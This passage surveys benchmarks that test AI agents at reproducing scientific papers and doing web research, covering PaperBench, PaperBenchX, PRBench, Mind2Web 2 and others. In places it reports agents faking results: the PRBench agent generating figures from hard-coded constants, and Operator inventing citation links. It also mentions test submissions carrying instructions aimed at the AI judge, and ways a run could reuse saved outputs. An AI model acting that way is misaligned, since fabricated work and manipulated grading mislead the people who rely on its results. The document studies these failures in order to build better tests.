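OpenAI later used PaperBench in the system cards for its new models, as one of several tests of whether a model could help improve AI itself. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran PaperBench on only the ten of its 20 papers that needed less than 10 gigabytes of external data each. Agents had one attempt per paper and no web browsing. The cards for the next three models in the table describe the same setup except for the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

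| Model | Date of card | Reasoning effort | Score on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High | 24% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Extra high | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | High | 39% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Extra high | Above 40% |

GPT-5's 24% isn't directly comparable with o1's 24.4% from early 2025, because GPT-5 worked on half the papers and couldn't look anything up online. The PaperBench sections of the cards also don't name the scaffold or the judge, and a change of scaffold alone had moved o1's score by 11 points. The similar scores therefore don't show that OpenAI's models had made no progress. For the same reasons, the 40% in November doesn't show that a model had caught up with the human researchers, whose 41.4% came from three papers that may not be among the ten.

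The scores in the table are easier to compare with one another. An improvement of 16 points on the same ten papers within three months is substantial, although the higher reasoning effort may account for some of it. The one-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is too small to be meaningful. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, warns that its margins of error can be too narrow for very small sets of tasks, because they reflect chance variation between attempts more than the choice of tasks. Later models may also have been trained on more of the papers' original code.

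OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest PaperBench score of any of its models so far. It concluded from the full set of tests that the model did not yet match a capable mid-career research engineer, which is OpenAI's threshold for "High" ability to improve AI.

By March 2026, OpenAI no longer listed PaperBench, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses three other tests for the same purpose. In Monorepo-Bench, an agent changes the code in a large internal repository and hidden test programs check its work. In MLE-Bench, it enters data-science competitions and succeeds if its result would earn at least a bronze medal. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, it must find the causes of problems that delayed OpenAI projects by at least a day. The first two are simpler to grade because they need no AI judge to check hundreds of requirements, but neither tests whether an agent can rebuild experiments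 from a published paper.

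## Grading only what a fresh run reproduces: PaperBenchX and other replication tests

PaperBench covers only machine learning and gives credit for code that never runs. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) instead has agents repeat experiments from 12 research areas, including antenna design, chemistry and robotics. An agent earns credit only for what its code produces when the evaluators run it again.

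The benchmark has 93 tasks, each from a different published paper, and 3,168 criteria in all. It is less varied than the number of areas suggests because, by the paper's inventory, 70 of the tasks concern antennas, other radio components or optical devices. The average score therefore mostly reflects how well agents simulate radio waves and light.

Agents use the same software as scientists in each field, such as the antenna simulator Ansys HFSS, or Quantum ESPRESSO, which calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. They have 4 to 72 hours per task, with a median of 7. Much of the difficulty comes from choices that a paper doesn't specify, such as the boundary conditions of a simulation. If these are wrong, a program can still run without errors and produce plausible numbers for a different physical system.

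### An expert solves each task first

A specialist in the field picks one claim from a paper and decides which conditions the agent must test, which alternative methods are acceptable and what evidence would support the claim. The specialist also sets up the software and writes the agent's instructions, then builds a private reference solution and runs it from start to finish. The task can proceed only once this solution works.

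The specialist then turns the required evidence into criteria, each with a weight, a scoring rule and a tolerance. Each criterion belongs to one of three stages. The examples below come from a public task about a grating, which is a stack of six thin layers with slots cut through it. The agent has to simulate how light interacts with the stack, first without slots and then with slots of four different widths.

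| Stage | What the criteria cover | Example from the grating task |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Assumptions, inputs and settings | The simulated grating has six layers, and the slots go all the way through |
| Execution | Whether the scientific software ran properly | The fresh run produces genuine simulator logs and raw data |
| Validation | Whether the results support the claim | The energy of the light adds up, and the results have settled to stable values |

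Next, the specialist reruns the reference solution in a clean copy of the environment to make sure it doesn't depend on leftover files. The team also scores trial submissions that are successful, partly successful or invalid. Some contain deliberate faults, such as an incomplete log, results copied from one version of a device to another, or instructions aimed at the judge. A rubric fails this check if it rewards a result that looks plausible but has no valid evidence. Finally, two independent experts review the task.

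The whole process took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or roughly ten hours per task. PaperBench's rubrics took much longer, and the papers' authors approved them. But PaperBenchX has an advantage in its reference solutions, which show that the computation can be done with the software and resources provided. Wu and colleagues don't report how human experts would do within the agents' time limits, so it is unclear how many of the tasks a specialist could finish in seven hours.

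### Clean replay

The agent can read the published results in the paper, so a matching number in its report proves little. Wu and colleagues therefore use a procedure called clean replay:

1. The evaluators delete all the outputs that the agent generated and start a fresh copy of the software environment.
2. They restore only the submitted package and run its main script, with no internet access and with fixed limits on time and memory.
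3. They freeze the files that this run produces, so that nothing can change them during grading.
4. Programs check whatever they can, such as units, file formats and whether a number is within its tolerance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judges the criteria that need scientific interpretation.
5. The task score is the weighted average of the scores on all the criteria.

The agent's report can direct the judge to a file but can't replace a missing one. If the script crashes halfway, the submission can still earn credit for any criteria supported by the files produced before the crash.

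A script that contains the paper's numbers could pass clean replay by writing them to a new file on every run, so the criteria also require simulator logs and raw data. To get full credit for a copied result, an agent would have to fake a full set of consistent records.

Starace and colleagues rerun every PaperBench submission, so Wu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks is misleading when it marks PaperBench as having no verification by replay. PaperBench differs from PaperBenchX because its code leaves, which carry roughly half the weight, require only that the source code "appears" to contain a correct implementation. A submission with no script to run scores zero on execution and results but can still earn all the credit for code. In PaperBenchX, even the modelling criteria need evidence from the fresh run, so a program that describes the grating perfectly but crashes before producing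 any files should score nothing.

Deleting the old outputs also closes a loophole. In PaperBench, a script could load results the agent had saved earlier and write them to a new file, which would look like a product of the fresh run.

### Results for ten setups

Wu and colleagues tested ten models on every task. The two OpenAI models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the other eight ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. A task counts as fully reproduced if its score is above 90%. The table's figures are percentages, except for the task counts and the number of turns, which are steps of the agent's work.

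| Model | Average score | Tasks above 90% | Modelling | Execution | Validation | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08 | 13 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 | 349 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.17 | 12 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 | 113 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.96 | 11 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 50.4 | 112 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07 | 9 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 238 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.52 | 7 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.8 | 259 |
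| Kimi K3 | 49.24 | 7 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 42.3 | 186 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.76 | 5 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 41.7 | 234 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.47 | 7 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 41.1 | 373 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.78 | 7 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 37.1 | 291 |
| HY3 | 27.53 | 2 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 19.7 | 197 |

On 71 of the 93 tasks, no setup scored above 90%. On 11 of the other 22, only one or two did. The top three models are too close to rank, since each is only one task ahead of the next. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks and Claude Fable 5 refused 13. Claude Opus 5 attempted those tasks instead, so the Fable scores partly reflect Opus 5's performance.

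GPT-5.6 Sol graded every submission, including its own. The team had tested the grading on its trial submissions but doesn't report how often the model's grades match those of human experts.

All ten models did worst on validation. This stage appears to carry about two-thirds of the weight, judging from the published averages. If so, an agent with perfect modelling and execution would still need about 85% on validation to pass. Agents scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution in 304 attempts, but those attempts averaged only 58% on validation, and 53 of them passed.

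Wu and colleagues conclude that validation is the agents' weakest stage, but the low scores may reflect earlier mistakes rather than poor checking. An agent that makes a mistake in its model will usually get the wrong results and then lose points on validation too.

Scores also varied a lot by field, averaging 84% across models in computational materials science and 34% for radio filters and related surfaces. These fields have only four and five tasks, respectively, so the averages could depend heavily on which papers the team picked.

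### A smartphone antenna that didn't match the paper

In one task, the agent has to build two versions of a smartphone with eight antennas that send and receive at the same time. It works in HFSS and has to reproduce several properties, including how much the antennas interfere with one another and how efficiently they radiate. The central requirement is matching, meaning that at the right frequency most of the signal enters the antenna instead of reflecting back.

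GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3%. Both submissions ran in the clean replay and met several criteria on interference, gain and electric currents. Opus 5's simulations were detailed, with more than half a million elements in each version, and they settled to stable values. But neither submission reproduced the antenna matching, because the reflections at 3.45 GHz were outside the required range. The antennas also failed the efficiency criteria.

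GPT-6 Astra defined an important length as a parameter but never used it in its model of the antenna. A judge that only looked for the length in the source code would have found it and might have given credit. PaperBenchX instead requires the simulated antenna to behave like the one in the paper.

### More turns did not bring higher scores

Across the ten setups, the correlation between the average number of turns and the average score was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten data points. The two Fable models used a third as many turns as GPT-6 Astra and scored within about a point of it. On the smartphone antenna task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 1,024 turns and scored 15.3%.

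The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that an agent would do just as well if it stopped sooner. A weak model may take many turns because it keeps running into problems. The two scaffolds may also fit different amounts of work into a turn. A better test would give the same model different turn limits on the same tasks.

Wu and colleagues think the accuracy of early decisions may matter more than the number of turns. They examined 200 attempts by four models and found that running the scientific software took between 52% and 63% of the time. An agent that sets up the wrong experiment can therefore waste most of its time running it.

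### Physics papers and invented data: PRBench

Several other benchmarks test replication outside machine learning. *ReplicationBench* (2025), one of the earlier ones, uses astrophysics papers, and even the best models scored under 20%. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 papers from 11 fields of physics. It counts a paper as reproduced if an agent writes the code from scratch and gets numbers that match the original results within a task-specific tolerance. Experts at Peking University first reproduced every paper themselves.

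The best of six setups was GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, with an average of 34%.

| Part of the grade | Weight | Score | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 5% | 78% | 3.9 points |
| Correct code | 30% | 43% | 12.9 points |
| Accurate data | 60% | 21% | 12.6 points |
| Delivering the required files | 5% | 92% | 4.6 points |

A quarter of the 34 points came from understanding the method and delivering files, which together carry only a tenth of the weight. Full success requires more than 90% on every part, and no setup achieved this on any paper.

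Some agents invented data. One agent, asked to simulate a chain of interacting quantum particles, wrote code that looked complete but skipped a crucial stage of the calculation. It produced the required figures from a simple decay formula with constants typed into the script, and several were wrong by orders of magnitude.

Qiu and colleagues grade the work in the container where the agent produced it, and they don't describe a clean rerun. But a rerun alone wouldn't have exposed this agent, because its scripts would have drawn the same false curves again. If the agent had guessed the constants better, the judge would have had to notice that the curves didn't come from the simulation. PaperBenchX requires raw data and simulator logs to catch cases like this.

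PRBench's results date from March 2026, so newer models may do better. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark published in November, gives some indirect evidence. Its agents carry out original physics research, and an attempt passes only if it meets every program check and every critical criterion. The best of its 26 setups passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. The tasks are too different to compare the results directly, but at least some agents can now complete demanding physics projects from start to finish.

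### Other ways to rule out copied results

Another way to prevent copying is to hide the answers. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 social-science papers that people had already reproduced. The agents received the original data and a description of the methods, but not the results, which agents in earlier trials had often copied. A program then compared each number with the published one. With the best setup, more than 80% of the statistical coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published values.

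These agents did much better than those in PRBench, but their task was easier. They started with the data and usually had to repeat a statistical analysis, while PRBench's agents had to build physical simulations. Hiding the published results from agents is simpler than checking logs, but it prevents them from using those results to find their own mistakes.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lets agents see the target result and doesn't rerun the agents' code. An AI judge traces each number to the run that produced it and, if the records leave doubt, recalculates it from the saved outputs. This saves a lot of computing, since a single task can use up to 96 hours on a powerful GPU. But unlike clean replay, it doesn't test whether the code would work on another machine. All 100 papers are from machine learning. The best agents reproduced 41% of the papers with released code, data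 and trained models, but only 15% of those without released code.

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports a much higher success rate. In 12 runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 of its targets. But the agent itself chose those targets and set the rules for what counted as a match, and different runs divided the same paper into different targets. The result shows that an agent can produce and document a replication by its own standards, but an expert might have chosen harder targets or stricter rules.

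### New data for old claims: ReplicatorBench

Kohler and colleagues distinguish reproduction, which uses the same data as the original study, from replication, which applies similar methods to new data. By this definition, PaperBench and PRBench test reproduction, although PaperBench uses the word "replicate". *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests replication in the stricter sense.

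ReplicatorBench uses 39 claims from fields such as economics, psychology and political science. Human researchers had already tested each claim on new data, using success criteria they fixed in advance. Twenty claims met the criteria and 19 didn't. The agent has to test each claim and reach the same verdict as the humans, so the benchmark tests whether agents can recognise a finding that doesn't hold up. PaperBenchX can't test this, because it includes only results that experts could reproduce.

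ReplicatorBench has 3,128 checkpoints, about as many as PaperBenchX has criteria, but most of them come from a standard form that the agent fills in for every study, whereas PaperBenchX's criteria are specific to each experiment. About two-thirds of ReplicatorBench's checkpoints cover facts extracted from the paper and the agent's research plan, so an agent can earn a lot of credit before it runs any analysis.

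Nguyen and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, all now old. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 claims (77%), o3 on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5 mini on 19. An agent that always answered "criteria met" would have agreed on 20.

The agents also had a lot of help, because they received the new data and existing analysis code. When GPT-5 had to write the code itself, it agreed with the humans less often. In a separate test, the models searched the web for the data that the human researchers used in 19 of the studies. GPT-5 found at least one of the required sources for 12 studies, but it found all of them for only three.

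## Required conditions and cited sources: Mind2Web 2 and later web research tests

Mind2Web 2 tests the kind of search that GPT-5 struggled with in ReplicatorBench, but on more everyday questions. An agent has to find facts on live websites, combine them into an answer and link to a page that supports each fact. Some grading criteria are critical, and the judge checks both whether the answer is correct and whether the linked pages support it.

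### 130 tasks that need patience

Most of the tasks are simple to understand but tedious to do. In one, the agent has to find two large English datasets of questions about images, each from a research group at a US university, and link to each dataset and its group. In another, it has to name the most recent winner of the Pritzker Prize for architecture, their highest degree, and the location and completion date of two of their projects. *Mind2Web 2* reports that seven people timed on 30 of the tasks took an average of 18 minutes and visited an average of 110 web pages per task.

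The tasks went through three stages of vetting:

1. Proposers wrote tasks based on their own search needs or on a list of subject areas, and supplied a draft answer or useful links.
2. Trained reviewers worked with the proposers to revise or reject tasks. They removed vague words such as "good" or "effective", and dropped tasks that a person could finish in under five minutes.
3. Validators did each task from start to finish. A task entered the benchmark only if at least two of them approved it.

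This process should catch impossible and ambiguous tasks. It does less to make the tasks typical of what people search for, because everyone involved was a computer science student or professional.

For 57 of the tasks, the correct answer explicitly depends on the date. Examples include the price of a product and whether a hotel has a room on a certain night. Even an answer key that someone updated before every test would be incomplete, since many different shopping lists can satisfy the same request. (The team excluded values that change almost constantly, such as exchange rates, because the judge could not check them reliably.)

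### Checking an answer is easier than finding it

The benchmark relies on answers being easier to check than to find, a property called generation-verification asymmetry. Someone may have to look through a hundred pages to find a dataset that meets all the conditions, but a judge with a link to it needs to open only one or two pages to confirm that it does. The same rubric also applies to any answer, whichever websites the agent visited.

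This advantage disappears for questions such as which hotel is the cheapest in a city, because the judge would have to repeat the whole search to confirm the answer. The team therefore avoided words such as "cheapest" and "list all" unless a fixed source could confirm the answer. It also required that a single web page be enough to verify each claim. As a result, Mind2Web 2 does little to test whether an agent can tell when it has found everything, or whether it can draw a conclusion that no single page supports.

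### Critical, non-critical and sequential criteria

The rubrics are trees with an average of 34 leaves, although the largest has 357. The judge scores each leaf 0 or 1, and every criterion is either critical or non-critical. For a branch *v*, whose score is *s*(*v*), the rule is:

- *s*(*v*) = 0 if any critical criterion directly below *v* scores less than 1.
- *s*(*v*) = the average score of the non-critical criteria directly below *v*, if all the critical ones score 1.
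- *s*(*v*) = 1 if all the criteria directly below *v* are critical and all of them score 1.

Suppose a user asks for a desk, a chair, a lamp and a wardrobe costing at most $600 in total, with a link to each. The budget is critical and the four items are non-critical. Each item is a branch with three critical leaves: the product is the right type of furniture, the link leads to it, and the page shows the stated price.

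| Criterion | Kind | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total is no more than $600 | Critical | 1 | 0 |
| Desk | Non-critical | 1 | 1 |
| Chair | Non-critical | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | Non-critical | 1 | 1 |
| Wardrobe | Non-critical | 0 | 1 |
| Score for the task | | 0.75 | 0 |

In list A, the wardrobe's page shows a different price from the one in the answer, so the wardrobe scores 0 and the list scores 3 ÷ 4. In list B, all four items are correct, but together they cost $640, which is over the budget, so the list scores 0. Keeping to the budget earned list A no points but allowed its other points to count.

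HealthBench has no critical criteria, so a reply that recommended aspirin for a child could still score 0.68. But critical criteria can be harsh, since a list that is $1 over budget scores the same as a blank page. Mind2Web 2 justifies this by arguing that an agent should get partial credit only for results the user could use by themselves. Three of four requested items would earn partial credit, but a chair that meets two of its three conditions would not, because it isn't what the user asked for.

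A critical criterion can be a branch, and then everything that counts towards its score becomes compulsory. If the wardrobe were critical, the wrong price in list A would reduce the whole list's score to 0.

Criteria can also be sequential, so if one fails, all the later ones fail too. The *Mind2Web 2* paper gives the example of finding a certain research paper and then its first author's email address. If both steps are non-critical, an agent that finds the right paper but gives the wrong address scores 0.5. An agent that finds the wrong paper scores 0, even if it gives the correct address for that paper's first author.

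*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark for web agents, uses a similar rule. Any criterion can have others as prerequisites, and it fails automatically if one of them fails. The partial score is the share of criteria met, so an agent that fails a prerequisite also loses credit for the criteria that depend on it, but keeps its other credit. Full success requires meeting every criterion.

### A judge that opens the cited pages

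Unlike WildBench's judge, the one in Mind2Web 2 doesn't have to rely on what it already knows. Each task has its own judge agent, in the form of a Python script that calls an AI model (OpenAI's o4-mini) for two kinds of work. The model acts as an extractor when it pulls facts out of an answer, and as a verifier when it checks them. Grading takes four steps:

1. Software saves the text and a screenshot of every page that the agents cited. This preserves the evidence in case a price changes later. If a site blocks automated visitors, a person loads the page instead.
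2. The extractor lists the names, prices and links in the answer. Its instructions are to leave a field empty if the information is missing, and never to make up a link.
3. The verifier checks some statements by simple logic, such as whether the total is within the budget. It compares others with the saved text and screenshot of the cited page. If the page is dead or irrelevant, the claim counts as unsupported.
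4. The script applies the scoring formula. To save money, it normally skips any check that an earlier failure has made pointless.

Attribution is a critical criterion wherever a link can reasonably be expected, so a correct price with no source gets no credit. This requirement makes answers easy for users to check, but a low score can reflect missing links as well as missing knowledge.

Checking attribution also doesn't establish that an answer is true. The judge treats cited pages as accurate, so an agent that accurately repeats a website's mistake passes. If two cited pages contradict each other, only one has to support the answer.

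Writing 130 of these scripts by hand would have taken too long, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted them. Software ran each draft and sent any error messages back to the model, which then reviewed its own work against a checklist. People corrected the scripts in two rounds. In the first, they inspected the criteria and the code. In the second, they tried each script on answers from six agents and fixed only serious errors, to avoid tailoring the scripts to those answers.

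Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained web research agents on tasks for which AI models had written the rubric trees and scripts, without this human correction. Automated checks removed about two-thirds of the 17,000 draft tasks. Human reviewers then examined a sample of 50 scripts and found two that crashed and six with faulty criteria. Some of the faulty scripts had no clear rule for failing an answer that cited no pages. After further filtering, 97 of 100 scripts matched their rubrics. A few bad scripts among thousands may do little harm in training, but in a benchmark of 130 tasks each one would distort the results of every agent tested.

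### How the judge reached 99%

To test the judge agents, a person who knew the tasks but had not worked on the scripts graded two answers to each of 15 tasks. The person and the judge disagreed on 35 of the 720 resulting verdicts on individual leaves. An experienced developer of the judge agents then reviewed the disagreements with the person and concluded that the judge had been right in 27 of them.

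The verifier had been too strict or too lenient in three of the eight remaining disagreements. In four others, the relevant text was in a collapsed section of a web page that the software hadn't captured. In the last, two cited pages gave different years, which the team didn't count as an error. That left seven mistakes in 720 verdicts, or 99.03% accuracy.

The figure depends heavily on the second look. Before that, the two sides agreed on 685 verdicts, or 95.1%. The person who reclassified the 27 cases had helped build the system under test, although many of the cases were probably clear once someone pointed to the right line on a page. Even if the judge had been wrong in all 35 disagreements, 95% would be a good result.

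Nobody re-examined the 685 verdicts on which the human and model graders agreed, so any shared mistakes remain undetected. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect fewer than one shared mistake in a sample of this size. But a misleading page could easily fool both a person and a model in the same way, and the test can't show how often this happened. A stronger test would have two people grade every leaf without seeing the model's verdicts, and a third person with no stake in the result settle their disagreements.

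As in PhysicianBench, small error rates add up over a whole answer. The seven mistakes could have affected up to seven of the 30 answers.

Attribution may be harder to judge in other settings. Xie and colleagues had two small open models label 500 pairs of claims and links as supported, unsupported or unknown. The models agreed on 91.8% of the labels. Most of the disagreements involved pages that wouldn't load or claims that the page supported only in part. The first problem is partly solved when people load blocked pages by hand, as they do for Mind2Web 2. The second is a matter of how strict a judge should be. (Peng and colleagues have since tested AI judges on a wider range of agents' work.)

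### Results from 2025

The team collected answers from ten systems between April and June 2025. The systems attempted the 120 tasks of the test set, which was private at the time. People attempted only the 30 tasks in the timing study.

| System | Partial score | Full success rate | Minutes per task | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 | 8.4 | 559 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1,362 |
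| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 0.18 | 7.4 | 3,357 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.42 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 585 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 0.18 | 2.6 | 1,428 |
| Claude Research | 0.32 | 0.10 | 7.4 | 742 |
| Perplexity Pro Search | 0.28 | 0.08 | Under 1 | 408 |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 0.26 | 0.11 | 13.7 | 209 |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 0.10 | 9.7 | 160 |
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 0.06 | Under 1 | 314 |
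| People (30 tasks) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 18.4 | 186 |

OpenAI Deep Research had about half the success rate of people and took less than half the time. The comparison is rough because people attempted only a quarter of the tasks, though the team chose these at random. Longer answers did not always score higher. Gemini wrote six times as many words as OpenAI's system but fully completed fewer tasks.

People failed the tasks almost half the time, mostly through carelessness. One person, asked for datasets from US universities, included one from the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada. Most of the tasks could be done, since at least one of the three people assigned to each task succeeded on 83% of them.

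Most systems did worse on the 57 time-varying tasks than on the others. Operator, which controls a web browser as a person would, did about as well on both, and so did people. This suggests the time-varying tasks weren't simply harder. Systems that rely on a search engine's stored copies of pages can miss what a live page shows today, such as which hotel rooms are still free.

### Invented links and unsupported claims

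Human reviewers also sorted the errors in one answer per task from each of five systems, using the same 30 tasks.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | ChatGPT Search covered Nobel Prize winners from 2004 to 2014, but the task asked for 2004 to 2024 |
| Broken condition | Operator's shopping list came to $1,277.97, against a budget of $200 to $600 |
| Invalid link | Operator made up three addresses that looked like pages from the Federal Reserve and Reuters |
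| No link | Operator gave the birthplaces of Nobel Prize winners without any sources |
| Unsupported claim | ChatGPT Search described the abilities of some characters and cited an irrelevant page |

*Mind2Web 2* defines an agent's hallucination rate as the share of tasks with at least one invalid link or unsupported claim. The rate was 23% for OpenAI Deep Research and at least 50% for the other four systems.

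That definition covers several faults. An invented source is much worse than an expired link or a misread price. People misread prices too, but those in the study never invented a link. Operator sometimes visited the right page but gave a slightly wrong address in its answer. These faults affect the user similarly, though, because they have to search again when a link doesn't support the claim.

### Later scores on the same test

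The models that Xie and colleagues trained are among the few with published Mind2Web 2 scores from 2026. All the figures are full success rates on 120 tasks.

| Agent | Full success rate |
|---|---|
| QUEST-35B | 30.7% |
| QUEST-30B | 28.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 28.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 16.7% |
| OpenResearcher | 14.8% |
| DR Tulu | 1.6% |

An open model with 35 billion parameters had therefore caught up with the best commercial system of mid-2025. The lead of 2.7 points is about three tasks, too few to show that QUEST-35B is better. OpenAI's score matches the 2025 result, and the QUEST paper's table has no Mind2Web 2 scores for newer models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, so the table is weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

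According to the changelog for the *Mind2Web 2* dataset, the team replaced fixed dates with relative ones in several tasks on October 23, 2025, and released the scripts for the test set the same day. Scores from before and after that date are nearly, but not exactly, comparable.

The comparison between QUEST-30B and Tongyi DeepResearch is more informative, because both started from the same base model. Tongyi did better on BrowseComp (43.4% to 37.0%), where each question has one short, hard-to-find answer. QUEST-30B did much better on Mind2Web 2, although Xie and colleagues had trained it on successful attempts by Tongyi. The main difference was that QUEST-30B's training tasks had rubric trees like those of Mind2Web 2. A model that is good at finding a single fact apparently doesn't become good at meeting many conditions and citing a source for each, at least without training for it.

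### Ten agents as financial analysts: RubricAtlas

Mind2Web 2 covers facts that someone can confirm on a web page, but many people use research agents for longer reports that compare, explain and judge. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten agents on this kind of work in Chinese finance, using rubrics that AI models built from 3,079 reports by professional analysts.

The models sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate, and listed the questions that analysts kept asking in each type. One question for oil and gas producers is what advantage a company has over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. The rubric breaks this question into three required results, one of which is a comparison with named competitors. Each result has a few yes/no criteria, and the whole benchmark has 8,160.

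The score for a required result is the share of its criteria that the report meets. It drops to 0 if the report offers a specified poor substitute, such as an industry average where the rubric requires named competitors. This works like a critical criterion in reverse, except that the rest of the report keeps its score. Questions count double if only a minority of the analysts' reports covered them, because Wang and colleagues consider them a sign of deeper analysis.

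All ten agents used the same scaffold, with a search engine and a page reader. Two AI judges graded the reports independently. The last two columns show the first judge's scores on the common and the less common questions. All scores are out of 100.

| Agent | Score from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Score from GPT-6 Luna | Common questions | Less common questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 54.2 |
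| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.0 | 48.1 | 65.8 | 51.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 57.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.5 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 50.4 |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 56.0 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 49.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 55.5 | 47.6 | 67.3 | 47.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 61.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.9 | 43.6 | 59.4 | 43.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.4 | 42.2 | 60.9 | 41.7 |

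The second judge scored the agents about eight points lower on average but ranked them in nearly the same order. The absolute scores therefore mean little unless the judge is named, but the gap between the top seven agents and the bottom three appears with both judges. Claude's lead over GLM-5.3 is within the margin of error.

Every agent lost more points on the less common questions, which also separate the agents better. For example, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro matched Claude on the common questions but trailed it by more than six points on the less common ones.

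The professional reports cover only about half of the questions for their own type (a median of 54%), because no single analyst addresses everything the group does. Claude's score of 59.5 therefore doesn't mean its reports were 60% as good as an analyst's. Wang and colleagues did not grade the professional reports in the same way as the agents', so we can't tell from the study whether analysts would score higher.

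The scores also measure completeness, and the AI judges had no web access, so a report with a full comparison of competitors could earn every point even if its production figures were wrong. Wang and colleagues tried to measure flaws in the arguments separately, using ten general rules about matters such as faulty calculations and poor use of evidence. They left these rules out of the score because the two judges agreed on them much less than on the completeness criteria (median kappa of 0.16, compared with 0.71).

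### From search results to a finished document

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents have to turn what they find on the web into a usable Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. In one task, the agent makes a presentation on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds. The presentation needs a title in dark orange, five sections based on reliable sources, a citation in the lower left of each content slide and a picture on the right. The team estimates that a person would need over two hours for an average task.

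Each task has about 25 criteria, grouped into roughly six milestones such as finishing the title slide. Programs check what they can, including the colour of a heading and the position of a picture, and AI models judge the rest. The table shows results, in percentages, for the strongest setups and for the same models with less help.

| Agent | Full success rate | Milestones completed | Criteria met |
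|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Perplexity's Comet browser | 2.7 | 35.4 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with screenshots | 0 | 21.8 | 46.7 |
| ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser | 0 | 21.6 | 40.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots | 0 | 16.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 0 | 20.6 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text only | 0 | 6.4 | 13.6 |

The best agent fully completed three of the 110 tasks, all of them text documents. Its partial scores were much higher, but they can be misleading. One of its slide decks met 59% of the criteria, yet the team considered it unusable because of its messy layout. The stricter partial score, based on milestones, was only 14% for that deck and better reflected its quality.

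Claude Opus 4.7 met 13.6% of the criteria when it could read only a text description of the screen, 39.1% when it could also see the screen, and 64.7% in Comet. An agent that can't see a slide is unlikely to notice that a picture covers the text. The rise from 39.1% to 64.7% comes from the scaffold, since the model was the same. Results like these are hard to attribute to a model alone, and the same is true of o1's scores on PaperBench. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so current agents may do considerably better.

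Comet passed 83% of the checks that required an exact match, such as a specific value, but only 65% of those on the position of objects and 61% of those on file structure. Of the 124 structure failures, 84 came from one seed task, an original that the team adapted to create others. Excluding those 84 failures, the pass rate on structure would be about 83%, the same as for exact matches.

The near-zero success rates may also partly reflect errors by the evaluators. An expert agreed with 82 of 100 evaluator verdicts (kappa 0.64), far below the 99% that the Mind2Web 2 team reports. If the evaluators wrongly rejected correct work on 5% of criteria, as in the PhysicianBench example, a flawless file with 25 criteria would pass only about 28% of the time. Gill and colleagues report that their own files pass every check, but they debugged the evaluators on those files until they passed, so this doesn't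 show that someone else's good work would pass.

### Evidence and analysis scored separately

Comet failed about a third of the checks on retrieved information, although the title of Gill and colleagues' paper suggests that agents have mostly mastered search. A larger benchmark, from Wang, Chen and colleagues' *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026), also suggests that search remains a weakness. They had GPT-5.5 turn simple trivia questions into 500 research tasks by repeatedly exploring the web and adding related questions. Each task has about 105 yes/no criteria, some for evidence and others for analysis.

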